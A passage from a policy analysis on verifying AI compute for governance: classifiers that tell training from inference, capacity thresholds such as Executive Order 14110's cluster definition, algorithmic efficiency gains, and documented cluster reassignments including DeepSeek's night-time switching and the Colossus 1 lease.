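| Training periods flagged | 980 | 98 |
| Other periods flagged by mistake | 180 | 198 |
| Share of flags that are right | 84% | 33% |

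The classifier is equally good in both columns. In the second column, training is so rare that false flags on the 9,900 periods without training outnumber correct flags by two to one.

Test results can hide this problem because researchers usually include plenty of training runs. In the telemetry study, 867 of the 1,404 runs (about 62 percent) were training, and about 97 percent of the classifier's training flags were correct. The classifier had a sensitivity of 98.9 percent and a specificity of 96.9 percent. At those rates, a training flag would be correct about 78 percent of the time if 10 percent of periods were training, and about 25 percent of the time if 1 percent were.

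The classifier's threshold can be adjusted. An inspector looking for secret training might accept more false alarms to miss less of it, while a cloud provider would probably do the opposite. Repeated readings also help, but their errors probably aren't independent, because a serving job that resembles training in one reading is likely to resemble it in the next. If the errors were independent, two flags in a row would be right 96 percent of the time even where only 1 percent of periods were training.

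Judging every chip separately would also be unworkable at a large site. If 100,000 accelerators were all running inference, a 2 percent error rate would produce 2,000 false training flags in each round of readings. An inspector would do better to combine the readings from all the chips on one job over days or weeks, and to consider the job's estimated size as well. Size matters because most training is small and would be legal under the proposed agreements, so even a correct training flag usually isn't evidence of a violation.

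Base rates make the site relevant even to a method that was meant to classify jobs without it. To interpret a flag, the inspector needs a reasonable estimate of how often that group of machines trains models, and the site's design and history are obvious sources for one. At a campus that trains 90 percent of the time, a training flag from the 98 percent classifier is almost certainly right, but a "not training" result would be right only about 84 percent of the time. The site label can therefore help someone decide which readings to double-check, though it can't replace them.

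### The need for access inside the site

Every method described so far requires records or measurements from inside the data center, or permission to visit it. This is a smaller problem when a developer rents its computing, because the provider is a separate company and already holds the data. But some of the largest developers, including Google and Meta, run their own data centers, so the company under inspection also holds the records. Heim and colleagues want their rules to cover such internal use, but a rule can't by itself make the records independent. Billing data is also incomplete because, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out, each provider sees only its own part of a customer's computing.

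Chip readings raise a similar problem because they normally reach the inspector through software that the operator controls. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Saleh K., 2026) notes that current GPUs offer little telemetry that an outsider can trust, and explores measurements of timing and memory behavior that don't rely on the manufacturer's counters. The 98.2 percent result depends on trustworthy readings. The researchers say that outside a cooperative setting, this would require protected access to the chip's counters, a signed channel to the inspector, and proof that nobody had altered the monitoring software.

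Gargiulo and Kulp's probe avoids the operator's software, but someone has to attach it to the hardware and make sure it stays there. They expect a regulator would probably need to monitor the site continuously. Extending their method from one chip to a large campus would be a major installation project, even if it stayed accurate.

Scher and Thiergart emphasize that access can often make up for missing technology. Inspectors with enough access to the code could tell whether a job was training without any new kind of sensor. The obstacle is secrecy, since governments may come to consider model weights and training methods as sensitive as the locations of nuclear weapons. Reuel and colleagues list classifying workloads and verifying them as separate open problems. The two differ because a provider may know what its machines are doing and still be unable to prove it to a rival government without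 revealing too much.

### Signatures that may converge

Better access wouldn't help if training and inference came to look alike. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that classification works only while the two have distinct computational signatures, and that the difference may shrink as the ways of running them converge.

Some of the simpler differences between training and inference are already unreliable. The telemetry study measured how much arithmetic chips do for each byte they fetch from memory, which is usually high in training and low when a model is writing an answer. Of 286 non-training configurations the researchers picked as edge cases, 101 fell within the range for training. Many of these involved reading a prompt, when a model processes many tokens at once, much as it does in training. The researchers concluded that a classifier has to track how the readings change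 over time. Communication between servers has also become less distinctive, now that operators spread one copy of a large model over many of them.

Heim and colleagues limited their list of telltale features to frontier training in 2024. A provider might keep a classifier accurate for a long time by collecting new labeled examples whenever hardware or software changed, if training and serving remained separate jobs. New examples would help less with reinforcement learning, where one job can alternate between generating rollouts and updating weights.

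## The view that rules should count capacity and ignore use

People who hold the third view would base rules only on a facility's equipment. An operator would have to file a report, get a license or stay under a limit because of what its machines could do, whatever jobs they ran. Inspectors would not have to decide how to classify a reinforcement learning job that alternates between rollouts and weight updates, because the accelerators, the power supply and the cables between racks stay the same in both phases.

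### Why capacity is easier to check than use

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes three properties that make computing practical to regulate. Large training runs need equipment that draws a lot of power, so outsiders can detect it. Governments can restrict access to advanced chips through export controls and licenses. The number of operations can be measured and roughly indicates how capable a model may be. The first two properties belong to the equipment, so they also hold for a site that serves models. US export controls already rely on properties of the equipment, since they identify restricted AI chips by performance thresholds.

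A facility's power supply, which is already metered, limits how many chips it can run. If each accelerator needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling and other equipment, a 300-megawatt supply can't run more than about 214,000 of them. An inspector who only wants this upper limit doesn't need to know what the chips are running, so it doesn't matter that, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* objects, power readings alone can't separate AI training from climate simulation or financial modeling. The inspector does need to know which chips the site has, because newer ones do more operations per watt.

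Capacity also changes slowly enough for periodic inspections to track, since adding chips or rebuilding a network takes months. Hall B at the invented campus switches workloads at ten every night, but a count of its chips in March would probably still be right in June.

Counting accelerators requires no access to code, weights or chip readings. An operator may be able to make training look like serving in a power recording, but it can't make 100,000 accelerators look like 10,000 to someone walking through the hall. It could still keep some of them in another building. Export controls give governments no way to verify where chips go after a sale, so the accuracy of a count depends on having a complete list of sites to inspect.

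### The cluster definition in Executive Order 14110

The United States briefly had a rule of this kind. *Executive Order 14110* (2023), which President Biden signed that October, set two separate reporting tests. One applied to any model that took more than $10^{26}$ operations to train, or $10^{23}$ if the training data was mainly biological sequences. The other applied to clusters, and its official text in the Federal Register has three conditions:

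- The cluster had "a set of machines physically co-located in a single datacenter".
- The machines were "transitively connected by data center networking of over 100 Gbit/s", meaning that each could reach every other through a chain of such links.
- The cluster's "theoretical maximum computing capacity" was at least $10^{20}$ operations per second "for training AI".

Despite its last three words, this definition depended on what a cluster could do, so one that had only ever served customers would have met it. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a cluster that met the definition had to report its existence, location and total computing power.

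These figures were to apply only until the Secretary of Commerce set more detailed conditions. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes the order as a precedent showing that governments can administer such reporting, but notes that nobody has tested whether the reports are accurate when companies try to evade the rule.

Even a count of capacity has to specify a number format, because chips work faster with less precise numbers. The order defined an operation without specifying one. Its threshold was $10^{20}$ operations per second, which 100,000 accelerators would have met at $10^{15}$ each. A full pod of 9,600 Google TPU 8t chips has a peak of about $1.2 \times 10^{20}$ operations per second in 4-bit arithmetic. If the 8-bit rate is half that, the pod exceeds the threshold in 4-bit arithmetic but not in 8-bit. The phrase "for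 training AI" might have excluded formats too coarse for training, but the order didn't identify them, and developers keep finding ways to train with lower precision.

The cluster test and the model test fit together fairly well. A cluster exactly at the threshold, running at 35 percent utilization, would take about 33 days to perform $10^{26}$ operations, so the government would have known about most places where a company could train a reportable model in a month. The fit was much worse for biological models, because a cluster of 100 accelerators, a thousandth of the reportable size, could perform $10^{23}$ operations in the same 33 days.

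### Working out the upper limit

The formula for a site's largest run shows how much an inspector can learn from a count. Take a site with 220,000 accelerators, roughly the size of the Colossus 1 cluster in Memphis. Treat each accelerator as having a peak rate of $10^{15}$ operations per second, and assume that a training job achieves 35 percent of it. The site then performs

$$220{,}000 \times 10^{15} \times 0.35 = 7.7 \times 10^{19}$$

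operations per second. The time it needs for $10^{26}$ operations is

$$\frac{10^{26}}{7.7 \times 10^{19}} \approx 1.3 \times 10^{6} \text{ seconds} \approx 15 \text{ days}.$$

In 90 days, or about $7.8 \times 10^{6}$ seconds, the facility could perform about $6 \times 10^{26}$ operations. A tenth of its accelerators would take about 150 days to reach $10^{26}$, ten times as long as the full facility.

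This calculation assumes that every accelerator works on one job, that the network can join them all, and that nothing interrupts the run. It also treats the chips as identical. The peak rate is about that of an H100 in 16-bit arithmetic, so a site with newer chips, or a run in an 8-bit format, could be considerably faster. Utilization is the least certain number because it depends on software that an inspector can't see. Changing it alone gives these results:

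| Utilization | Days to reach 10²⁶, all 220,000 | Operations in 90 days, all 220,000 | Days to reach 10²⁶, 22,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 26 | 3.4 × 10²⁶ | 263 |
| 35% | 15 | 6.0 × 10²⁶ | 150 |
| 50% | 11 | 8.6 × 10²⁶ | 105 |
| 100% | 5 | 1.7 × 10²⁷ | 53 |

Only the bottom row is a true upper limit, since no software can exceed the peak rate. The other rows are estimates of what a competent operator might manage. Suppose a treaty prohibited runs of $10^{27}$ operations and inspectors visited every 90 days. The full site couldn't complete such a run between visits at 35 percent utilization, but it could at anything above about 58 percent. That would be high for a large run but is physically possible, so an inspector has to decide how much unexpected efficiency to allow for.

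The calculation also needs a time limit, because any cluster can eventually reach any total. In practice, the limit is the age of the hardware. With 2,200 accelerators, a run of $10^{26}$ operations at 35 percent utilization would take about four years, and by then the owner would probably have replaced the chips. A capacity count is best at ruling out large runs at small sites. At the full site, it establishes only that the operator completed somewhere between zero and six such runs in a quarter.

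### Sites that only serve users

A capacity rule treats a company that answers customers' questions all day the same as one that pretrains a new model, if they own the same equipment. How much this matters depends on what the rule requires. Reporting a cluster's location and size would be a small burden on the owner, and Epoch AI already publishes estimates of both for many large sites. A cap on capacity would be a far greater burden. If, as McKinsey forecasts, inference accounts for about 60 percent of AI's power demand in 2030, the cap would mostly restrict the use of existing models, which some of the proposed agreements are meant to leave unrestricted.

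Supporters can answer that flagging a serving site isn't a false alarm, because its owner could start training there without installing anything. This is a good answer if the rule is meant to identify where large training runs are possible, but a weaker one if it is meant to slow development, because a cap that ignores use gives a company no credit for moving chips from training to serving. A company at its limit would give up whatever it valued least, which could be safety research.

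In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) face the same problem at the level of whole companies. They want to restrict the computing that AI companies spend on making models more capable. Their simplest option is to count everything a company does, which would be easy to apply and hard to evade. They propose a narrower definition, partly so that companies can spend the rest of their computing on safety, and partly because outside access to models spreads power and information about what the models can do. But they would still rather count some harmless work by mistake than miss work that speeds up development. That preference makes over-inclusion easier to accept, though they evidently don't think it justifies counting everything.

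The network condition in the executive order suggests a partial solution, similar to the wiring restriction that Scher and Thiergart propose. An owner who intends only to serve text could divide the machines in a hall into groups joined by links slower than 100 gigabits per second. Each group would then count as a separate cluster, probably far too small to report. Such a rule would still ignore use, but owners could show by their wiring that they had given up the ability to do a large training run.

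### One model, several sites

The words "in a single datacenter" leave a large gap in the reporting rule. Ten halls of 22,000 accelerators contain as many chips as the full site in the calculation. On one fast network, their theoretical maximum would be $2.2 \times 10^{20}$ operations per second, more than twice the executive order's threshold. If the halls were in ten different cities, each would have about a fifth of the threshold, and the owner would have had no cluster to report. If slower connections between the cities halved utilization, the ten halls could still perform $10^{26}$ operations together in about 30 days.

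Counting everything an operator owns or rents, wherever it is, would fix this for a company with its own data centers, but a customer can rent from several providers or in several countries. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a proposal for providers to add up each customer's chip-hours and set warnings at fixed fractions of a legal threshold, without looking at the customer's code or data. The providers would also have to combine their totals, or a customer could stay below the warning level with each provider.

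Counting the whole fleet closes the gap but makes the upper limit less informative. A company with two million accelerators would count as able to perform $10^{26}$ operations in about 40 hours, even if it uses three quarters of them for customers and would never interrupt that service. So a fleet count can show that a company with 2,000 accelerators isn't training a frontier model, but it reveals little about the few companies that most concern regulators. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) responds by adding up a company's chip-hours in a common unit and then classifying them by use, which brings back the problem a pure capacity rule was meant to avoid.

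### When better algorithms need less computing

Every capacity rule also depends on an assumption about how much computing a dangerous or advanced model requires. If developers learn to train equally good models with fewer operations, a cluster that was too small to train such a model can become able to do so without adding chips.

Recent evidence for this comes from Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, who led the 2020 paper behind the $6N$ rule. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than $10^{26}$ operations to train. Public estimates had typically been too high. According to the Chinese outlet 机器之心, in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026),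 Kaplan also wrote that as research becomes more productive, a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without any single run above $10^{26}$ operations, even if it did nothing to slow its own work. Anthropic has clarified that the figure for the Claude models includes reinforcement learning, according to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong.

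At 35 percent utilization, then, the full site in the calculation could have trained most of these models in less than 15 days each. How quickly the requirement will keep falling is uncertain. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), a paper from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, put gains in algorithmic efficiency at about sixfold a year, somewhat above earlier estimates. If that rate continued and applied equally to runs of every size, the computing needed to match a model that takes $10^{26}$ operations today would change as follows:

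| | Today | In one year | In two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations needed | 10²⁶ | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |
| Accelerators needed to finish in 90 days | 37,000 | 6,100 | 1,000 |
| Days needed by 22,000 accelerators | 150 | 25 | 4 |

backslashN considers this very bad news for agreements that rely on verifying computing. Plan A, a proposal for slowing AI development, assumed that companies could safely publish their algorithms because inspectors would monitor every cluster large enough to use them. If unmonitored clusters soon become large enough, publishing the algorithms would help the people who run those clusters.

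The table may overstate the problem, partly because many algorithmic improvements work better at larger scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example in which a mixture-of-experts design improves efficiency by 1.1 times in a run of $10^{20}$ operations but by 4 times in a run of $10^{25}$. If real improvements follow that pattern, the owner of a small cluster gets less than the full sixfold gain, and the largest clusters keep more of their advantage.

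The strongest models may also need more computation than the typical Claude model. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, points out that a statement about most models still allows the largest to exceed $10^{26}$ operations. Nesov guesses that Claude Fable 5 took about $3 \times 10^{26}$ and that newer methods save a factor of about three, so matching it would still take about $10^{26}$. These are one commenter's guesses, but they show that the answer depends on which capabilities a rule is meant to control.

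The more important reply is that total capacity reflects a company's whole research program, while the size of the final run leaves out the failed experiments that made it efficient. Kaplan still regards computing as perhaps the most important resource for AI research, since experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all use it. Total capacity may therefore remain a reasonable guide to how fast a company can advance, even when its largest run is modest. This argument applies to companies making the discoveries, but not to one that copies a published method and needs only enough chips for the final run.

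Regulators could also lower the thresholds as algorithms improve. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic has argued since June 2026 for a threshold of $10^{25}$ operations for large developers in the United States, a tenth of the figure in California's and New York's laws. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects in EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) that it would burden smaller developers and favor richer ones. Sacks puts leading models at about $10^{27}$ operations, a hundred times the proposed threshold. For the Claude models that took fewer than $10^{26}$, the figure is less than ten times the threshold, so the proposal is closer to the frontier than his comparison suggests.

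Sacks's point about cost still holds, and it applies more strongly to clusters. About 3,700 accelerators could perform $10^{25}$ operations in 90 days at 35 percent utilization. A capacity rule that covered every such cluster would also cover many more ordinary serving sites than a rule set at $10^{26}$. Each time the threshold is lowered to keep up with better algorithms, the rule therefore covers more of these sites.

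### The same problem for thresholds on training

This objection also applies to a rule that counts only training operations. The laws in California and New York use a threshold of $10^{26}$ operations to identify frontier models, and the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than $10^{25}$ operations. To apply such a threshold, someone has to decide which computing was training and then add it up. Even an accurate total would indicate less about the model each year, because the same number of operations would produce a more capable one.

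Growth in spending has the opposite effect on a fixed threshold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that the computing used to train frontier systems has doubled about every six months, and cites a recommendation to raise the European threshold to $10^{26}$ for that reason. A fixed threshold can therefore cover more and more models from companies that keep scaling up, while missing increasingly capable ones from developers who rely on better methods.

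Smaller runs also fit in more places, which makes a site's label a less reliable guide to where to inspect. Hall B at the invented campus has 20,000 accelerators and a network that limits a training job to 20 percent of peak. It would need about 289 days to perform $10^{26}$ operations, so an inspector today might reasonably ignore it as an inference hall. With sixfold annual gains, it could produce an equally good model in 48 days after one year and in 8 days after two. The label "inference site" would then no longer be a reason to leave the hall uninspected, even though the hall itself had not changed.

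Some of the progress may not appear in training totals. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, observed that laws on frontier AI largely assume that better models come from larger pretraining runs, while major companies were turning to methods such as having a model reason for longer before it answers. This extra reasoning is inference, so a threshold on training omits it, but a count of capacity at least includes the machines that do it.

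## How often do operators change what a cluster does?

A label based on a hall's use may become wrong when the operator gives the chips different work, though a count of the chips stays correct. How much this matters depends on how often operators make such changes, and nobody publishes a systematic record of them. The evidence consists of a few companies' statements about themselves, one securities filing, and press reports citing unnamed sources. The changes they describe range from a nightly routine to a single move after about two years.

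### Serving by day and research by night

The most exact account of a daily change is *Day 6*, from early 2025, by the Chinese developer DeepSeek. It describes the system that served the company's V3 and R1 models. Demand was high during the day and low at night, so DeepSeek used all the nodes for serving at the daytime peak and gave some of them to research and training at night.

Over 24 hours on February 27 and 28, 2025, serving occupied 278 nodes at its peak and 226.75 on average. Each node had eight H800 chips, Nvidia's version of the H100 for the Chinese market. The average agrees with the cost DeepSeek published, since 226.75 nodes at $2 per chip-hour come to exactly the $87,072 a day that it reported. The share of the peak that was free for other work, averaged over the day, was

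$$\frac{278 - 226.75}{278} = \frac{51.25}{278} \approx 18.4\%$$

or about 410 chips.

The share must have been much larger at some hours. If all the free time fell within eight hours of the night, about 154 of the 278 nodes, more than half, would have stopped serving at the same time. "Inference cluster" would still describe the day as a whole quite well, because serving took 82 percent of the node-hours, but it might not describe those eight hours, when most of the machines could have been doing other work.

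DeepSeek didn't say how it divided the free nodes' time between research and training, and some research is itself inference, so 18 percent is an upper limit on these nodes' use for training that day. At the rates used for Colossus 1 earlier ($10^{15}$ operations per second for each chip and 35 percent utilization), 410 chips would need just under 12 weeks to perform $10^{24}$ operations and about 22 years to perform $10^{26}$. A serving site with 220,000 chips that freed the same share would have about 40,000 available on average. Those could perform $10^{26}$ operations in just under 12 weeks, if one job could efficiently use chips that are only available intermittently.

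Operators can also try to fill the quiet hours with more inference instead of training. DeepSeek gave automatic discounts at night, and the more customers such discounts attract, the fewer nodes are free for training.

Anthropic may have a similar routine, but the evidence is weaker. Axios' *AI's compute wars*, from April 2026, cites one unnamed source who said the company schedules training around peak hours to reduce costs. The source gave no amounts, and the remark doesn't establish that the same machines do both training and inference, though that would be the obvious way to save money.

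### What it takes to move a machine

Moving a node from serving to training mostly takes software changes. The scheduler, the program that assigns jobs to machines, stops sending new requests to the chosen nodes and lets them finish the ones they have. It then closes the serving program, starts the training program and loads what the training program needs. When the nodes return to serving, the training job saves a checkpoint and the serving program reloads the model's weights.

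In a large system, the scheduler may have to reassign nodes in groups. DeepSeek ran each decoding unit, which generates output, across 18 nodes, so shutting down a unit frees all 18 at once. Serving already requires good connections between those nodes, which makes them more useful for training than 18 machines scattered around a building.

Loading the weights can be quick. A model with 400 billion weights takes up 400 gigabytes at one byte per weight, so loading fifty copies means reading 20 terabytes from storage. DeepSeek reports that its file system can read about 7.3 terabytes per second from a cluster of 180 nodes. At that rate, loading all fifty copies would take about three seconds, and a system a hundred times slower would need less than five minutes. DeepSeek uses the same file system to load training data, save checkpoints and support inference, so it doesn't need separate storage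 for each kind of work.

A training job has to load more data for each weight. A common method stores a high-precision copy of the weight and two running averages based on its past corrections. Together these take about 12 bytes per weight, or 4.8 terabytes for the same model. But the chips can divide this data among themselves, so the storage system doesn't have to deliver a full copy to each group.

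Text training data needn't tie the job to one place either. At four bytes per token, K2-Horizon's 15.1 trillion pretraining tokens would take up about 60 terabytes, and a connection of 100 gigabits per second could transfer them in about 80 minutes. Video collections can be far larger, so an operator might prefer to train near them.

Low-level software, such as drivers, often takes hours to install or requires a reboot, whereas the software packaged with a job restarts easily, according to Meta's 2024 account of its training clusters. Nightly switching is therefore practical only if both jobs can run on the same low-level software. One slow machine holds up a large training job, so an operator may also want to test borrowed nodes before adding them.

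The time lost in switching limits how short a useful loan can be. If it takes time $a$ to put the nodes on the new job and time $b$ to return them, a loan of length $T$ loses a share of

$$\frac{a+b}{T}$$

The table uses two invented cases. In one, the operator only restarts jobs, which takes 15 minutes each way. In the other, it also replaces low-level software, which takes three hours each way.

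| Length of loan | Share lost, 15 minutes each way | Share lost, 3 hours each way |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 50% | All of it |
| 8 hours | 6% | 75% |
| 1 week | 0.3% | 4% |
| 90 days | 0.02% | 0.3% |

Lending capacity overnight makes sense only if the switch is quick. When a change lasts months, even a slow switch uses up almost none of that time, so the operator's decision depends mainly on which work is worth more.

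The training job itself can be a bigger obstacle. A large pretraining run usually divides its work among a fixed number of chips. If fifty nodes join at 10 p.m. and leave at 6 a.m., the operator may have to stop the run twice, divide the work differently each time and restart. Some software can add and remove whole copies of the model more smoothly, but the job still has to adjust to a changing number of chips. Small experiments and tasks that split into independent pieces, such as writing synthetic text, fit better into a few hours.

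### Product launches and regular reallocation

OpenAI made a less routine change in spring 2025, when ChatGPT's new image generator became unexpectedly popular. Nolan (2025), in *Sam Altman says ChatGPT’s viral image-generation AI is ‘melting’ OpenAI’s GPUs*, reported on March 28 that the company had temporarily limited how many images people could make. Okemwa, in *Sam Altman says ChatGPT's viral Ghibli effect*, reported that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later said in an interview that the company had also borrowed computing capacity from research and slowed down some features.

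There is little reason to doubt that the borrowing happened, since the account is the operator's own and not especially flattering. Altman did not say how much computing was borrowed or for how long. He spoke of the episode as past in an interview clip that appeared on May 20, so the borrowing could have lasted anywhere from a few days to about eight weeks. It is also unclear how much training stopped, because research computing supports other experiments too.

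OpenAI limited its users even while it was borrowing computing capacity from research. Anthropic kept tighter limits on some paying customers at peak hours until May 2026. Neither company would have needed those limits if it had been able and willing to move enough chips to inference to meet demand.

In a May 2026 interview on the podcast Invest Like the Best (*Krishna Rao*), Anthropic's chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, said there is a level of computing for model development that the company "will not go below", even when this makes customers harder to serve (transcript in Sozai's *Inside Anthropic’s $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*). Part of the fleet is therefore always working on new models, which limits how much Anthropic can switch to serving customers.

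Above that floor, Anthropic divides its computing among model development, use by its own staff and serving customers. Rao said the company can change the division "on a relatively short time horizon". The podcast's notes mention daily meetings about it, but these may not change the division every day.

Rao also said that Anthropic uses Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs "fungibly", with all three platforms supporting all three kinds of work. An outsider could therefore infer little about how the chips in an Anthropic hall are used from knowing which company made them. Getting to this point took several years, because Anthropic had to build its own compilers, which translate programs into instructions for a particular chip, and a layer of software that assigns work across the platforms. A year or two earlier, Rao said, the company would have struggled to absorb a large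 delivery of mixed hardware quickly. Much of the effort of switching is one-time engineering like this, which makes each later switch easier.

As a finance chief, Rao has an interest in presenting the company as efficient, and his remarks were about the whole fleet, so they don't show that every site keeps changing. He said Anthropic tries to give each generation of chips the work it does best, which is a reason to keep many of them on the same work. A company can also shift the balance of its fleet by reassigning only a small part of it. An operator with twenty equal clusters, ten for training and ten for serving, can raise training from 50 to 55 percent of the fleet by reassigning one cluster, and the labels on the other nineteen stay accurate.

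Reassigning chips is also hard on staff, because a manager who lends them to a product launch takes them from colleagues who were using them. In *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, Kim quotes Brockman as saying that OpenAI's most intense internal conversations are about who gets computing power, because every team has people whose productivity depends on it.

Some reallocations don't move chips between training and serving. OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it would shut down Sora, its video app. Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026) connected the decision with the high demand for computing. If OpenAI gave Sora's chips to another product, their workload would have changed, but they would still have been used for serving.

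### How Colossus 1 changed hands

The largest documented change involves Colossus 1 in Memphis, which Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, built in 2024 to train its Grok models. Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, acquired xAI in February 2026 and now runs the AI business as SpaceXAI. According to Musk, training had moved to Colossus 2, a newer and larger site, by early May.

Colossus 1 may never have been purely a training site. 凤凰网科技's *SpaceX对外出租AI算力内幕曝光* (2026), a Chinese account of Bloomberg's reporting, describes SpaceX using it both to develop Grok models and to run them. Just before the lease became public, xAI gave customers two weeks' notice that it would retire several older Grok models. In *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal* (2026), the software developer Simon Willison wondered whether xAI had been serving those models from Colossus 1. That is only a guess, but it fits the timing.

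On May 6, 2026, Anthropic announced that it would take all of the site's capacity, more than 220,000 Nvidia chips and 300 megawatts. Its *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* lists three changes that took effect the same day. The company doubled the five-hour usage limits on paid plans for Claude Code, its programming tool. It also ended the lower peak-hour limits for Pro and Max subscribers and raised limits for developers who connect their own software to its Opus models.

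The higher limits don't prove that Colossus 1 was serving customers that day, because Anthropic expected to get the capacity "within the month" and also credited its other recent computing deals. Anthropic said the new capacity would directly help Pro and Max subscribers, which most naturally means that machines in Memphis would answer their requests. But the statement would also be true if Anthropic moved other work to Memphis and served subscribers with the chips this freed elsewhere. The announcement doesn't rule out training at the site either. The site certainly changed users, and we can reasonably infer that it also changed from mainly training to mainly serving.

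SpaceX disclosed more of the terms in its S-1, the document a company files before first selling shares to the public. Anthropic had agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 for capacity at both Colossus 1 and Colossus 2, according to a passage Willison (2026) quoted on May 20. The fee was lower in May and June 2026, while the capacity was still growing. Three years at the full rate would total about $45 billion.

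Either company can end the agreements early with 90 days' notice. Musk wrote that SpaceX could reclaim the computing if Anthropic's AI harmed humanity, and he later said that it might need the capacity back if computing became extremely scarce. An outsider who classified Colossus 1 as an inference site in May could therefore count on the lease for only about three months at a time.

### Why SpaceX leased it out

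Musk said he had been impressed by Anthropic's staff and was comfortable with the lease because training had already moved. This explains why the site was available, but not why training had moved.

*SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) and 凤凰网科技 both relay a technical reason for the rental that unnamed people gave Bloomberg. SpaceX had planned to train its most advanced models on three campuses working together. Colossus 1 is more than 10 miles from the other two, and SpaceX ran into delays connecting the sites, which aging network equipment made worse. Colossus 1 also had several generations of chips, whereas SpaceX had built Colossus 2 and 3 more uniformly around Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. SpaceX concluded that renting out the older site was worth more than fixing it.

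Distance alone can't have been much of a problem. A signal takes about 0.16 milliseconds to cross 16 kilometers of optical fiber and return, while a step of a large training run can last several seconds. The bottleneck was more likely the amount of data the connections and older equipment could carry, which SpaceX could have increased by spending more.

Analysts at the South Korean firm Mirae Asset Securities emphasized Colossus 1's mixture of chips. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design couldn't be used* puts the mixture at roughly 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 20,000 GB200s. According to Tom's Hardware, faster chips waiting for slower ones cut utilization to a reported 11 percent, compared with 40 percent or more at Meta and Google.

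The mixture can explain only a small part of that gap. An H200 has the same peak arithmetic rate as an H100, and a GB200 chip has about 2.5 times that rate in 16-bit arithmetic. If every chip worked at the pace of an H100, the site would keep

$$\frac{220{,}000}{150{,}000 + 50{,}000 + 2.5 \times 20{,}000} = 88\%$$

of its combined peak. A site that would otherwise reach 40 percent utilization would fall to about 35 percent. If the 11 percent figure is right, most of the loss came from elsewhere, perhaps the network, the software or idle chips.

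Even at 11 percent utilization, and counting every chip as an H100, Colossus 1 could perform $10^{26}$ operations in about 48 days. According to Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than $10^{26}$ operations to train. The site was a poor fit for a plan to link three campuses, but it was a capable training cluster both before and after SpaceX leased it out.

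Money is another explanation, compatible with all of these. SpaceX was preparing to sell shares, and Tom's Hardware mentions reports that Colossus 1 had more capacity than Grok's users needed. The Mirae analysts estimated that the site could earn $5 billion to $6 billion a year, about as much as xAI was losing. The S-1 later listed Anthropic's payments as $15 billion a year, but that covers capacity at both sites.

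Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing* presents the arrangement as even more profitable, citing an analysis by the data company PitchBook that found SpaceX would recover its investment in under a month. PitchBook used a cost of $2.7 million per megawatt from an earlier draft of the S-1. That figure probably leaves out the chips, since Bernstein's estimates imply roughly $30 million per megawatt for a fully equipped site. Even at $30 million, 300 megawatts would cost $9 billion, which Anthropic's full payments would cover in about seven months, before subtracting running costs, so SpaceX had a strong financial reason to lease the site even if its network had worked perfectly.

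Ji reported in *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth* that Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, suspected SpaceX was giving up on keeping Grok among the leading models. SpaceX's later statements contradict this. The company wrote in its S-1 that Grok 5 was in training at Colossus 2, and its chief financial officer, Bret Johnsen, said it hadn't abandoned Grok.

The leases at Colossus 2 are the best evidence that SpaceX had more than technical reasons for renting out computing, because mixed chips and an old network can't explain why it also rented out part of its newest site. Clubic's *SpaceX : l’IA « Colossus » au cœur d’un data center géant* (2026) reported that Reflection AI, a startup that makes open models, would join Anthropic as a tenant, paying $150 million a month from July 1 for GB300 chips at "Colossus". Those chips are probably at Colossus 2, since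 Anthropic had taken all of Colossus 1 and the Mirae analysts counted no GB300s there. SpaceX rented out computing because customers were willing to pay for it, though the technical problems may explain why it gave up all of the older site.

An outsider trying to predict the next change can estimate when a site's chips will fall behind the newest generation, but can't easily foresee when a competitor will offer $1.25 billion a month.

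A site's label can also become misleading even if no chip switches between training and inference. In May 2026, SpaceX was training Grok 5 in one part of Colossus 2 while providing capacity at the site to Anthropic, which might use it for training or serving, so the label "training site" described SpaceX's own project but not necessarily the rest.

Colossus 1 fits a pattern in which companies train their largest models on the newest chips and use older ones for other work. Nadella expects Microsoft's Atlanta site to take on data generation and inference eventually, and Rao's remark about giving each generation of chips its best work is consistent with this pattern. SpaceX moved its training out of Colossus 1 less than two years after the site opened. If other companies do the same, a large training site might be used mainly for training for about as long as its chips remain among the best.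 Its owner could return it to training by installing new chips.

### Sites that keep one use

Companies have little reason to announce that a data hall is doing the same work as last year, so continuity is hard to document. Meta came closest in 2024, when it described dozens of clusters that ran thousands of training jobs a day for hundreds of teams. The jobs ranged from a couple of minutes on a single chip to work that needed thousands of machines at once. Although the jobs changed constantly, the clusters could have remained training clusters throughout. However, Meta also said it used them flexibly, including for work that had to run around the clock, and it didn't specify whether all of that work was training.

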